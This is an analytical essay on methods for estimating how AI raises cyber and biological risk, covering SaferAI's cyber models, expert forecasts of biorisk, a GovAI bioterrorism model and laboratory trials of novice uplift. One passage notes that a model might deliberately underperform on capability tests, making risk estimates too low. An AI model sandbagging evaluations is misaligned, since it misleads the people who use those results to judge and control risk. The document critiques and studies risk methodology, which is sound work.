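Without AI, the gangs make 200 attempts a year. An attempt has to pass all three steps, so 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 12% of them succeed. The expected loss is therefore 24 successful attacks at $200,000 each, or $4.8 million a year. With AI, there are 300 attempts, about 18% succeed, and each success costs $220,000, so the expected loss is about $11.9 million. This is about two and a half times as high, because the number of attempts and the success rate each rise by about half, the cost per success rises by a tenth, and these increases multiply.

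Small errors multiply in the same way. If the true value of every factor with AI is 10% below the estimate, the loss is $6.4 million and most of the uplift disappears. Errors in different directions partly cancel, but a panel that is generally too impressed by AI will tend to overestimate every factor.

### Which factor caused the rise

A defender would want to know where the extra $7.2 million comes from. Changing one factor at a time explains only part of it. The better success rate would add $2.5 million on its own, the extra attempts $1.2 million, the extra gangs $1.0 million and the higher damage $0.5 million. These add up to about $5.1 million, and the rest of the rise comes from the factors acting together. Making the changes one after another accounts for the whole rise, but each factor's share then depends on the order. The higher damage adds $0.5 million if it comes first and $1.1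 million if it comes last.

Logarithms solve this problem because they turn multiplication into addition. Each factor's share of the uplift is

log(change in the factor) / log(change in the total)

The number of gangs accounts for about 20% (log 1.2 / log 2.5), the attempts for 24%, the success rate for 45% and the damage for 10%. More than half of the success rate's share comes from the encryption step.

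Murray and colleagues use the same formula in their cyber report. They derive it from Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change. On a log scale, a factor contributes the same amount in every order, so the average equals that amount.

The shares can mislead when some factors fall, because Murray and colleagues scale them so that their absolute values add up to 100%. If AI doubled the number of attempts and halved the damage, the shares would be +50% and −50%, although the total would not change. A 1% rise in one factor and a 1% fall in the other would give almost the same shares. The shares therefore show which factors drove a change, but not whether the change was large enough to matter.

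### From four answers to a distribution

The analyst fits a probability distribution to all four numbers that an expert gives for each question. The distribution describes how plausible the expert finds each possible value.

For probabilities, SaferAI uses the Beta distribution. It covers only values between 0 and 1, so it can't produce an impossible probability, and it can lean to either side. Its height at a value x is proportional to

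x^(α−1) × (1 − x)^(β−1)

where α and β set its position and width. Suppose an expert thinks a gang's chance of getting in is most likely 66%, and is 80% confident that it lies between 50% and 80%. A Beta distribution with α = 10 and β = 5.6 fits this answer well. Its peak is at 66%, but its mean is 64% because the lower tail is slightly longer.

Quantities such as the number of gangs have no natural upper limit. For these, SaferAI uses the PERT distribution, a Beta distribution stretched between a lower limit a and an upper limit b. With its peak at m, the mean is

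(a + 4m + b) / 6

The limits usually lie outside the expert's range, because 75% confidence in a range leaves a 25% chance that the true value is outside it. Suppose the expert's best guess is 60 gangs, and the expert is 75% confident that the number lies between 45 and 110. Limits of about 30 and 180 fit this answer fairly well. The mean is then (30 + 4 × 60 + 180) / 6 = 75 gangs.

The hand calculation used 60 gangs. Using 75 would raise the expected loss from $12 million to $15 million without any change in the expert's opinion. Murray and colleagues ask experts for the most likely value because research suggests that people find it easier to give and tend to report it anyway. But they warn that combining most likely values directly is statistically unsound, because the result is neither the mean nor the most likely value of the total.

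### The network behind the total

SaferAI represents each scenario as a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of nodes and arrows in which each node's probabilities depend only on the nodes with arrows pointing to it. Arrows run from the benchmark levels to the risk factors, and from the risk factors to the total risk. When the analyst sets a level for each benchmark, the network uses the estimates for those levels. An analyst who is unsure what a model can do, or who thinks criminals use several models, can spread the probability over several levels.

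Keeping the benchmarks separate is useful now that the best models solve all of Cybench. An analyst can set Cybench to its highest level and keep BountyBench lower until there are newer results.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also recommends Bayesian networks, as part of a method for setting and measuring quantitative limits on cyber risk. These networks can combine many kinds of information about AI systems and the outside world. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues compare Bayesian networks with several alternatives. Fault and event trees are easy to follow but handle causes that affect several steps at once poorly. Diagrams of every path through a victim's computer network become unwieldy as that network grows.

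The cyber models use only part of this flexibility. Each attack step depends on a benchmark level and on the previous step, so the network is mostly a clear way to write down a long multiplication. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that it can't be used to estimate some probabilities, such as how likely one step is to work given that a different one did.

### Running the simulation

There is no simple formula for the distribution of the total, so the analyst uses Monte Carlo simulation, which approximates it by repeated random sampling:

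1. Pick one expert at random, with equal chances for all.
2. Draw a value for each factor from that expert's distributions.
3. Multiply the values to get an annual loss.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and collect the results.

Five invented draws from two experts, A and B, are enough to show how it works:

| Expert | Gangs | Attempts per gang | Success rate | Damage per success | Annual loss |
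|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 4.5 | 15% | $190,000 | $7.1 million |
| B | 90 | 6 | 22% | $260,000 | $30.9 million |
| A | 48 | 5 | 17% | $210,000 | $8.6 million |
| B | 70 | 5.5 | 19% | $240,000 | $17.6 million |
| A | 62 | 4 | 13% | $180,000 | $5.8 million |

The mean loss is $14.0 million and the median is $8.6 million. Two of the five draws are above $10 million, so the estimated chance of exceeding that amount is 40%. With thousands of draws, the analyst can estimate any percentile in the same way.

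Taking all the values in a draw from the same expert raises the result, because B's high values then occur together. Multiplying the column averages instead gives only $12.1 million. Both of B's draws exceed $10 million and none of A's do, so the 40% figure mostly reflects doubt about which expert is right. A decision-maker who saw only the combined distribution might not realise that neither expert is very unsure.

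One extreme estimate can also dominate the mean. If eight experts expect a loss of $10 million and a ninth expects $500 million, the mean is about $64 million and the median is $10 million. The ninth expert may be the only one who has noticed a real danger, so dropping the estimate would be a mistake. But readers need to see both the mean and the median to know that one person's estimate accounts for most of the mean.

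### A bad year and a bad average

Each draw in SaferAI's simulation is a possible value for the average annual loss, not for the loss in a single year. The spread of the draws shows how unsure the experts are about that average, and leaves out random variation from year to year.

The difference between the average annual loss and the loss in a particular year matters most for rare disasters. Suppose every expert is certain that an attack on a power utility has a 1% chance of succeeding each year, and that a successful attack would cost $1 billion. The average loss is $10 million a year, and every draw in the simulation gives that figure. The simulation would therefore put the chance of losing more than $100 million next year at zero, when it is 1%.

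According to the methodology paper's abstract, the approach produces statements of the form "X % probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages". The simulation as built can support such a statement about the average annual loss, but not about the loss in a particular year. Murray and colleagues mention a possible extension with two loops. The outer loop would draw the values of the factors, as now, and the inner loop would use them to simulate individual years. This extension would make the model harder to explain, but anyone planning for a catastrophe needs its estimates of the losses in individual years.

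### Results of the nine cyber models

SaferAI ran the simulation for all nine scenarios at three levels of AI capability: no useful AI, the best AI of late 2025, and an AI that saturates both benchmarks. In seven scenarios, the expected loss was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI. The exceptions were ransomware against large companies and espionage against a defence contractor. At saturation, the estimated losses were significantly higher than with the AI of late 2025.

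The rise at saturation is partly built into the method, which assumes that a higher-level AI can do everything a lower-level one can. The result of seven out of nine is more informative, although the choice of scenarios favours uplift, while the LLM estimators used for eight of the nine may understate it.

With the AI of late 2025, the uplift was largest for invoice fraud by an amateur. The LLM estimators' rationale was that AI can write personalised emails and gather information about victims. The uplift may well be real, but neither benchmark tests these skills, so the estimates seem to be based on the LLMs' prior knowledge of AI rather than on the benchmark level.

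For the attack on a large electricity utility, the estimators consistently wrote that current AI couldn't give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits. They thought an AI that saturated the benchmarks probably could. Murray and colleagues report that the estimators often described such narrow bottlenecks, where attackers gain little until AI gets past one obstacle. An analyst who drew a smooth line between two capability levels could miss the jump in attackers' gains once AI gets past the obstacle.

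More skilled attackers did not consistently gain more or less than amateurs. None of the four main factors dominated, and the same factor could drive the uplift in one scenario and fall in another. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest driver. The estimators argued that more attacks raise the risk of detection by the police and require infrastructure that the attackers may not have.

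Murray and colleagues measured how much the distribution of the total risk would change if the value of one factor were known. No single factor explained most of the uncertainty, so better data on success rates alone, for example, would still leave a wide range for the total.

The results for individual attack steps are harder to use. The report's summary names Execution, Impact and Initial Access as the steps with the most uplift, while the detailed results add Lateral Movement and Privilege Escalation. The pattern of uplift also varies between scenarios, so choosing defences from either list would be risky for a company.

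The paired scenarios were meant to show whether AI helps attackers move on to larger victims. The ransomware models showed little sign of this, since the number of gangs attacking small companies rose but the number attacking large ones increased little. For electricity utilities, the number of attackers rose more for large targets than for small ones, especially at saturation, but the number of successful attacks rose less. These results can't establish whether attackers switched to larger victims, because a gang that switches should disappear from one model and appear in the other, and SaferAI estimated the two numbers separately.

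### Two scenarios where risk seems to fall

In the espionage scenario, all four main factors fell when the attackers used the AI of late 2025. The LLM estimators' rationale was that such tools would create extra work and could mislead their users. Their rationale for the ransom in the attack on a large company was similar.

Access to AI could reduce skilled attackers' success for a while, but it shouldn't reduce it by much for long, because they can stop using a tool that makes them less effective. The estimators acknowledged that top state hackers could limit the problem.

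The other cause is the LLM estimators' narrow ranges, which can lower the mean even when the most likely value goes up. Suppose that, for the number of attacks per year, the limits and the most likely value of the two distributions are as follows:

| | Lower limit | Most likely | Upper limit | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0 | 10 | 200 | 40 |
| With AI | 5 | 15 | 30 | 15.8 |

The most likely number of attacks is 50% higher in the second estimate than in the baseline, but the mean is 60% lower. The mean fell because the baseline's upper limit of 200 contributed 33 of the 40 attacks in its mean, and the second estimate has a much lower upper limit. If 200 attacks a year were possible without access to AI, they should still be possible with it.

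The problem probably affects more than these two scenarios. Some factors also fell in the scenarios on data theft with bought passwords, the sale of stolen passwords, and attacks that flood a service until it fails. The total still rose in all three because increases in other factors outweighed the falls, but the reported uplift for these scenarios is probably too small.

An analyst could keep uncertainty about the baseline from looking like an effect of AI by asking experts for the change relative to the baseline and applying it to every baseline draw. If AI raises the number of attacks by half, a draw of 10 becomes 15, a draw of 200 becomes 300, and the mean rises from 40 to 60. This method works less well for probabilities, which can't exceed 100%, and it assumes that AI has the same relative effect across the whole range.

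### Success at one step and the next

An attack's chance of success is the chance of the first step, times the chance of the second given that the first worked, times the chance of the third given that both worked, and so on. SaferAI asks experts to assume only that the previous step worked. This gives the same result if nobody can reach a step without passing all the earlier ones, since success at step two then implies success at step one. Murray and colleagues argue that it gives the same result because one failure ends the attack, but they also say that the steps need not be in the order in which the attacker carries them out, and then the argument doesn't hold in general.

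A bigger danger is that experts may forget which victims attackers are still facing at the later steps. Suppose an attack has three steps, and each works 90% of the time against the poorly defended half of companies and 10% of the time against the well-defended half. Each step then works 50% of the time on average, and multiplying the three averages gives a success rate of 12.5%. The true rate is 36.5%, because most attackers who pass the first step are inside a poorly defended company. Their average chance of success is therefore 82% at the second step and, for those who pass it, 89% at the third.

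Experts who think about the typical company at every step will therefore make the total too low. Baselines built from general statistics about companies have the same problem. The total could also be too high, because the model leaves out the traces that a noisy break-in leaves. In scenarios that cover a wide range of companies, differences between victims probably matter more than these traces, so the total is more likely to be too low.

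### Better odds and more attackers

In the worked example, AI raises the expected damage per attempt by about two thirds, which should attract new gangs if their income rises in proportion. The experts may have considered this when they estimated the number of gangs. But within one expert's answers, the simulation draws the number of gangs and the success rate independently, so a draw with an unusually high success rate is no more likely than any other to include many gangs.

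Suppose there are either 50 or 100 gangs, each making one attempt, and the success rate is either 10% or 30%, with both values equally likely in each case. If the number of gangs and the success rate are unrelated, the average is 15 successful attacks, and the worst case of 30 has a probability of 25%. If the higher success rate always occurs with the larger number of gangs, the average is 17.5 and the worst case has a probability of 50%. Leaving out this connection would lower the estimated average slightly but halve the estimated probability of the worst case.

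The connection has limits. More gangs compete for the same easy victims, and a wave of attacks may bring more attention from the police.

### Missing routes and rare disasters

Leaving out unlisted methods always makes the estimated loss too low, but it can make the estimated uplift either too high or too low. Suppose attackers in the worked example have a 5% chance of finding another way to encrypt the files whenever the listed methods fail. The success rate for that step becomes 43% without AI and 52.5% with it, so the uplift at that step falls slightly, from 1.25 times to 1.22 times. If AI is good at finding unusual methods and raises that 5% to 20%, the success rate with AI becomes 60% and the uplift becomes 1.4 times.

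Very large losses cause a similar problem. Suppose 99% of attacks cost $150,000 and 1% cost $20 million. The mean is about $350,000, more than twice the typical loss. A specialist who has worked on 50 attacks has a 61% chance of never having seen a $20 million attack, and could easily give an estimate close to $150,000. The PERT distribution can't correct this because it stops at a fixed upper limit.

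Murray and colleagues say in the methodology paper that their method probably underestimates total risk where a few extreme cases cause much of the harm, and they recommend modelling those cases separately. An analyst could, for instance, ask how often an attack costs more than $10 million and how much such attacks cost on average. If AI makes both extreme and ordinary attacks more common, the current method will also understate the uplift.

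### Fixed defences and open access

SaferAI assumes that defences stay as they are, which makes the total too high if companies improve theirs. If better backups in the worked example bring the chance of successful encryption back down from 50% to 40%, the loss with AI falls from $12 million to $9.6 million, still twice the baseline. To cancel the uplift, defenders would have to reduce the overall success rate from 18% to about 7%. That is well below the 12% without AI because AI also increases the number of attempts and the loss from each success.

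SaferAI justifies the assumption by arguing that attackers will probably adopt AI before defenders do. This is plausible for small companies with few security staff, but less so for banks and defence contractors, and it becomes less plausible for everyone the longer the estimates stay in use.

The models also assume that every attacker gets full use of the AI's dangerous capabilities, which overstates the loss if the developer's safeguards keep some attackers from doing so. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. This factor should apply only to the uplift. If 30% of attackers get access, multiplying the whole $12 million by 0.3 gives $3.6 million, which is less than the $4.8 million loss without AI. The other 70% can still attack without AI, so the expected loss is 0.3 × $12 million + 0.7 × $4.8 million, or about $7 million.

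The simulation also assumes the benchmark result is correct. If the testers failed to bring out a model's full ability, or the model deliberately underperformed, every factor that depends on the score will be too low at the same time. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues expect that including this possibility would affect the total more than any other quantity in the model. Narrowing the experts' ranges would help little if the panel had based its answers on the wrong capability level.

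### From nine totals to one

A government would probably prefer one figure for all cybercrime. Expected losses can be added even when the scenarios are related, but percentiles can't. If each of nine scenarios has a 10% chance of exceeding some loss, the chance that all of them do so together could be anywhere from almost zero to 10%, depending on how closely they are linked. They probably are linked, because they all depend on how useful AI turns out to be.

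The scenarios can also overlap. The model for stolen passwords includes the damage from ransomware attacks by people who buy the passwords. If an analyst added a separate scenario for gangs that buy passwords, the sum would include that damage twice. Any sum of the scenarios would also leave out much of cybercrime, which is why Murray and colleagues do not offer a total.

An analyst could also ask the same panel to estimate the total annual loss directly, then compare that estimate with the simulation's result. If the panel estimated $40 million and the simulation gave $12 million, the analyst could ask the experts which factor was too low or what the model had left out.

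## Forecasting biological risk directly from a test result

An analyst can ask experts for the probability of the final harm if AI reaches a certain test result, instead of estimating each step of an attack. In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reported such forecasts from 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Twenty-seven of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the others knew one of the two.

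The participants estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They then estimated it again for 13 scenarios in which AI had a particular capability by early 2026. In one scenario, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists who had taken the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The VCT measures the ability to fix problems in virology experiments.

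| Assumption | Yearly risk, median expert |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to complete a demanding virology task | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards are protection against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) and a law requiring sellers of synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders. In the median forecasts, they remove about 90% of the increase. The institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar to the experts'.

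A forecasting question with a fixed threshold gives the probability of exceeding it, but only a minimum for the expected loss. A 1.5% annual chance of more than 100,000 deaths means at least 1,500 expected deaths a year, and the true figure could be many times higher.

Individual forecasts also vary widely around the medians. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The panel's median for 2028 was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. People who disagree this much about the level of risk could still agree on how much a test result should change their estimates. The fivefold rise may therefore be more informative than either of the two probabilities, if it measures what it seems to.

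### A condition met five years early

Most experts expected AI to reach the capabilities in the study between 2030 and 2040, and most participants thought it would not match the best team on the VCT until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute then tested current models with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 matched the best team in April 2025, a few months after the survey. The institute thinks AI has probably met another of the conditions, a strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

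Parry and colleagues' panel gave its 0.3% forecast after o3 had passed the test, so the pass alone doesn't establish that the yearly risk is now 1.5%. The panel's definition of harm was slightly wider, since it also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage, so if anything its forecast should have been higher than 1.5%.

Different people took part, and some may not have known about the VCT result. They may also have given the test less weight than the first group did. And the first group's 1.5% may never have been a forecast of the effect of passing the test by itself.

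### What the condition tells a forecaster

Most of the first group expected AI to pass the VCT after 2030, but they had to answer as if it had passed by early 2026. This meant imagining a world in which AI progress was years ahead of their expectations. By 2028, such a world would probably have better AI models of every kind, more people using them, and governments that had had less time to prepare. A good forecaster should account for all this, but none of it is an effect of the skill that the test measures.

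Imagine 1,000 possible futures. In 100 of them AI progresses quickly and the risk in 2028 is 2%. In the other 900 it progresses slowly and the risk is 0.1%. The average risk across all 1,000 is 0.29%. Suppose AI passes the test by early 2026 in 90 of the fast futures and 45 of the slow ones. The average risk in those 135 futures is 1.37%.

A forecaster who accepted these assumptions would raise the estimate from 0.29% to 1.37% on hearing that AI had passed, nearly as large a rise as in the study. Yet in this example the test result has no effect on the risk. It only shows that the future is probably one of the fast ones, so a developer who removed the virology skill from its model would not reduce the risk.

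The comparison can also understate the effect of a capability, because the unconditional forecast already includes some chance that AI will pass. If a forecaster puts that chance at 10%, the overall risk at 0.3%, and the risk if AI passes at 1.5%, then the risk if AI doesn't pass must be about 0.17%. The risk if AI passes is five times the overall risk, but nine times the risk if it doesn't pass. The study's 0.3% is therefore not a baseline in the sense used for the cyber models.

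The forecast with safeguards has the same problem. A country that makes sellers screen their orders may be more careful about biological risks in general, and its other precautions would make the law look more effective than it is. If the country passed the law after a frightening incident, the law could instead look less effective than it is.

To isolate the effect of a capability, an analyst could ask for two forecasts with the same date and the same general level of AI progress, one in which the public can use models with the virology skill and one in which developers have removed that skill. This comparison is harder to imagine than a test score, but it is closer to the choice a developer faces. The analyst could also ask for forecasts of the years after a given test result, first supposing it occurs in 2026 and then in 2030. If the two forecasts differ a lot, much of the result's apparent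 effect probably comes from the speed of progress.

Parry and colleagues came closer to this by asking about possible results of a future laboratory trial, all for the same year. The median risk estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7% when forecasters were asked to suppose that 5% of novices completed the tasks without AI and 25% with it. Fixing the year removes one difference between the forecasts, but forecasters would still learn something about how fast models were improving from a 25% success rate.

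### The GovAI model

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report published by the research organisation GovAI, makes the longer inference from a test result to a risk. It covers only "lone wolves", meaning individuals or groups of up to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. It defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

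The starting point is a hypothetical trial in which AI raises the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering who can complete a demanding virology task by 10 percentage points, from 1% to 11%. Righetti also assumes that AI does well in a second test, on planning an attack. The model then multiplies six inputs, the first four of which differ between three groups of people. Arrows mark the values that change with AI:

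| Input | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could complete the task | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who would also succeed outside a laboratory | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Number per million who would try in a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
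| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

The evidence for these inputs varies greatly in quality. The population figures come from American statistics on degrees and wealth, which Righetti scaled up to the world. The number of deaths comes from the history of natural epidemics. He estimated the share who could complete the task by combining a published expert estimate, the institute's 2025 survey and error rates in other technical work. He used records of terrorist plots and other crimes to estimate success outside a laboratory.

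The estimate of how many people would try is much weaker. Righetti compared past attempts to obtain biological weapons with other rare violence, such as attempts to assassinate US presidents, and made a judgement. The 20% chance of an epidemic relies heavily on private conversations with experts. He also gives it as the product of three rough probabilities, 40%, 50% and 80%, but they multiply to 16%. Rounding this up to 20% raises the final risk by a quarter.

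Multiplying the table's values for the case without AI gives about 0.008 attacks a year by people able to carry them out, or about one every 120 years. A fifth of these become epidemics, so the yearly risk of an epidemic is 0.16%. The values with AI give about one attack every 18 years and a yearly epidemic risk of 1.1%. Righetti's simulation gives a yearly risk of 0.15% without AI (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.05% with AI (90% range 0.15% to 12.75%).

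Righetti reports that expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. At $8.75 million per life, a value the US government uses, the extra 12,000 deaths correspond to about $100 billion. But the 2,000 and 14,000 figures seem to be medians, and a cost-benefit calculation needs means. A 0.15% chance of 2.5 million deaths already gives 3,750 expected deaths, not 2,000. Righetti's 90% range for the baseline runs from 146 to 35,000 deaths. If the distribution is as lopsided as this range suggests, its mean is about 9,000, more than four times the published figure.

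### Where the sevenfold rise comes from

The trial result alone does not raise the risk sevenfold. Righetti also assumes that AI helps the other two groups and that more people try because success has become more likely. Making these changes one after another, with the values in the table, shows how much each adds:

| Change | Yearly risk of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.16% |
| Science graduates' success at the task rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
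| PhDs' success also rises from 20% to 40% | 0.59% |
| Others' success also rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.69% |
| Twice as many science graduates and others try | 1.14% |

The 10 percentage points from the trial roughly triple the risk, and the rest of the increase comes from assumptions that the trial would not test. Those assumptions are reasonable, since people are more likely to attempt something they expect to succeed at. But quoting only the trial result and the final risk would suggest that the trial supports the whole increase.

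Even the tripling may be an overestimate. People in the hypothetical trial work on the task for three months, but Righetti estimates that only about a third of attackers who put in one month would continue for three. Some would continue for much longer and might gain more from AI, so the average gain is hard to work out. If the average gain were three points instead of ten, the final risk would be about 0.7%.

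Righetti also varied the simulation's inputs for science graduates. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when only their success rate at the task rose to 10%, and below 33,000 when only the number who try rose to one per million. When both rose, expected deaths exceeded 100,000 a year, because more people try and each is much more likely to succeed.

Some inputs matter far more with AI than without it. PhDs account for about three quarters of the risk in the baseline, but about a fifth with AI. An error in the inputs for science graduates could therefore go unnoticed in the baseline and still distort the result with AI.

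Righetti, for example, gives conflicting figures for the success of the groups without PhDs outside a laboratory, with 50% in the text, 26% in the main tables and 33% in the summary table. Using 50% for both groups raises the baseline risk only from 0.16% to 0.20%, but it raises the risk with AI from 1.1% to almost 2%.

The uncertainty is justified because the success rate depends on who completes the laboratory task. General records suggest a rate of about 20%, but Righetti argues that people who manage a very difficult task are unusually capable, so they should also do better afterwards. With AI, people with more ordinary abilities would complete the task, so the upward adjustment should shrink. He leaves the rate unchanged because he assumes that AI's help with planning roughly makes up the difference.

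### One question or six

An expert who is asked for the risk directly has to get from the test result to an estimate in their head. The estimate can account for routes to harm that no risk model includes, such as an accident or an attack by a state. It can also rest on a few vivid news stories, and nobody could tell that from the number.

Estimating the risk step by step makes the reasoning visible, but it requires numbers that few biologists have thought about carefully, such as how many PhDs in a million would attempt mass murder in a given year. Small errors in these numbers also multiply, as they do in the cyber models.

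Splitting a question into parts does not ensure agreement either. In a review of earlier work, Righetti mentions that Bunn and Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism but reached vastly different conclusions. He cites literature on terrorism risk that recommends simple models, a written discussion of the threat, and estimates from experts with a range of views.

The 2025 survey also asked participants about some of the separate inputs, which allows a rough comparison of the two routes. Their median answers imply that about 11% of biology PhDs could complete the task. Righetti summarises their answers on how many PhDs would try each year as 1 to 100 per million. Combined with his other inputs, the lower figure gives a yearly risk from PhDs alone of about 0.2%, close to the direct forecast of 0.3%, while the higher figure gives 22%.

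Nobody who expected a 22% risk every year would answer 0.3% to the direct question. Righetti suspects that some participants misread the question about attempts, and he gives their answers little weight. This seems right, but it means he used his sense of what the result should be to choose an input. If analysts reject the estimate for a step whenever the total looks implausible, the total is partly a direct forecast.

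Righetti's baseline looks compatible with the direct forecast. He counts epidemics with at least 10,000 deaths, but his range for their size starts at 100,000, so nearly all of them would also meet the institute's definition. Lone wolves would then account for about half of the institute's 0.3%, and accidents, organised groups and states for the rest. The agreement is only weak confirmation, because he drew on the same survey for several inputs.

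Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model in March and April 2025. Each was to spend about five hours on it. They gave a range for every input, saw the overall risk their answers implied, and could then give a different overall estimate. Several did, though most stayed fairly close to the model's result. The medians of their overall estimates were a yearly risk of 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it. GovAI's web summary of *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* presents these two figures as Righetti's own conclusion, but the full report gives 0.15% and 1.0%.

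The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's estimates and reasoning, so they may have anchored on his numbers. Their agreement with him is weaker evidence than it would be if they hadn't seen his estimates first. Some found the procedure difficult. One complained that it would compound errors and wrote, "I lose track of what I think as I work through". Another worried about counting the same effect twice.

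Overall estimates did not remove every inconsistency. The six experts' median risk tripled with AI, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. Taken literally, these medians would mean that epidemics become less than half as deadly when AI helps the attacker. The mismatch probably arose because Righetti took a separate median for each quantity, and the middle answers came from different experts. It would be safer to calculate the change for each expert, then take the median of those changes.

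In biology, the step-by-step approach has another drawback, because a detailed explanation of why an attack might work could help someone carry it out. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that, to avoid this in an earlier tournament with 169 participants, the Forecasting Research Institute kept the questions about catastrophic pathogens out of the main discussions and asked for forecasts without written reasons.

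Righetti publishes his reasoning for most inputs, but he withholds some of the reasoning behind the 20% chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and offers more details to some decision-makers on request. This is probably the responsible choice, but readers who doubt the 20% can only try a different number in the online version of the model, without knowing what the experts told him.

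## Checking the estimates against evidence

Changing a number in Righetti's model changes the risk, but doesn't show the reader which number is right. SaferAI's mapping has the same weakness. To show that the mapping is wrong, someone would have to observe a quantity that the experts estimated, such as how often people succeed at a task when they have an AI model of a given level. Experiments can supply some of these observations, and crime statistics might supply others. Where neither is available, analysts can check how well the same experts forecast other events, or whether different methods give similar answers. These checks are weaker evidence because they don't involve observing the estimated quantity itself.

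### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct evidence comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet only (76 people). For eight weeks, the participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They had safety training but no instructions for the tasks. The AI models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

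The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four of the participants with AI (5.2%) and five of those without it (6.6%) did so.

With so few successes, the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of finding a significant difference. They had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%, but the tasks proved much harder than expected. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, draws "some confidence there was not a large effect" from the results in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and that conclusion seems about right.

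After seeing the low completion rates, the team decided to fit a single statistical model to all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Much of the information in these estimates probably comes from cell culture, the one core task that most participants completed (69% with AI and 55% without).

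Multiplying the ratios for the separate steps of an attack can overstate the ratio for the whole attack. Applying 1.42 to each of the three core tasks would give 2.9 for the whole sequence, more than twice the model's own estimate. One likely reason is that the same able people tend to pass every task, with or without AI. The 1.42 is also an estimate for a hypothetical new task, not for the three in the trial.

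AI did seem to help people get further. The team divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of them a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a lead at the first step of a task carries over to the later ones. In a separate analysis of how far each person got, the estimated probability that AI helped was 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

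Righetti, a senior author of the trial, had assumed in his bioterrorism model that AI would raise science graduates' success rate at a demanding virology task from 1% to 11%. The trial's results make an elevenfold effect very unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models. If AI instead multiplied the success rates of all three groups by 1.32 and changed nothing else, the model's estimate of the yearly risk of an epidemic would rise from 0.16% to 0.21%. Using the upper end of the interval, it would rise to 0.38%. Even these estimates go beyond the evidence, because the trial supplied the materials, tested the tasks separately and included no experienced biologists.

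### Good answers on paper

The result surprised many experts because AI had done so well on benchmarks. One of the trial's researchers, in a post for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), recalls that o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Anyone who inferred from that score that a novice with o3 could work like an expert would have been badly wrong.

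Novices gained much more from AI on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Both studies used models of the same generation, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain the difference. But only ten people, none with a science background, worked on six of the eight problem sets in the computer study, and all participants knew whether they had AI.

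AI models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. The inference gap therefore has at least two parts. The first is between what a model can answer and what a person gets out of it, and the second is between a good answer and a physical result. An expert who gives a single estimate has to judge both at once. Asking experts about each part separately would make it easier to use results like these, since one study bears on the first part and the laboratory trial bears on both together.

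Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might help a model identify what had gone wrong. METR warns that such trials may underestimate how much AI can help people who have learned to use it well. The data give this only limited support, because participants who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

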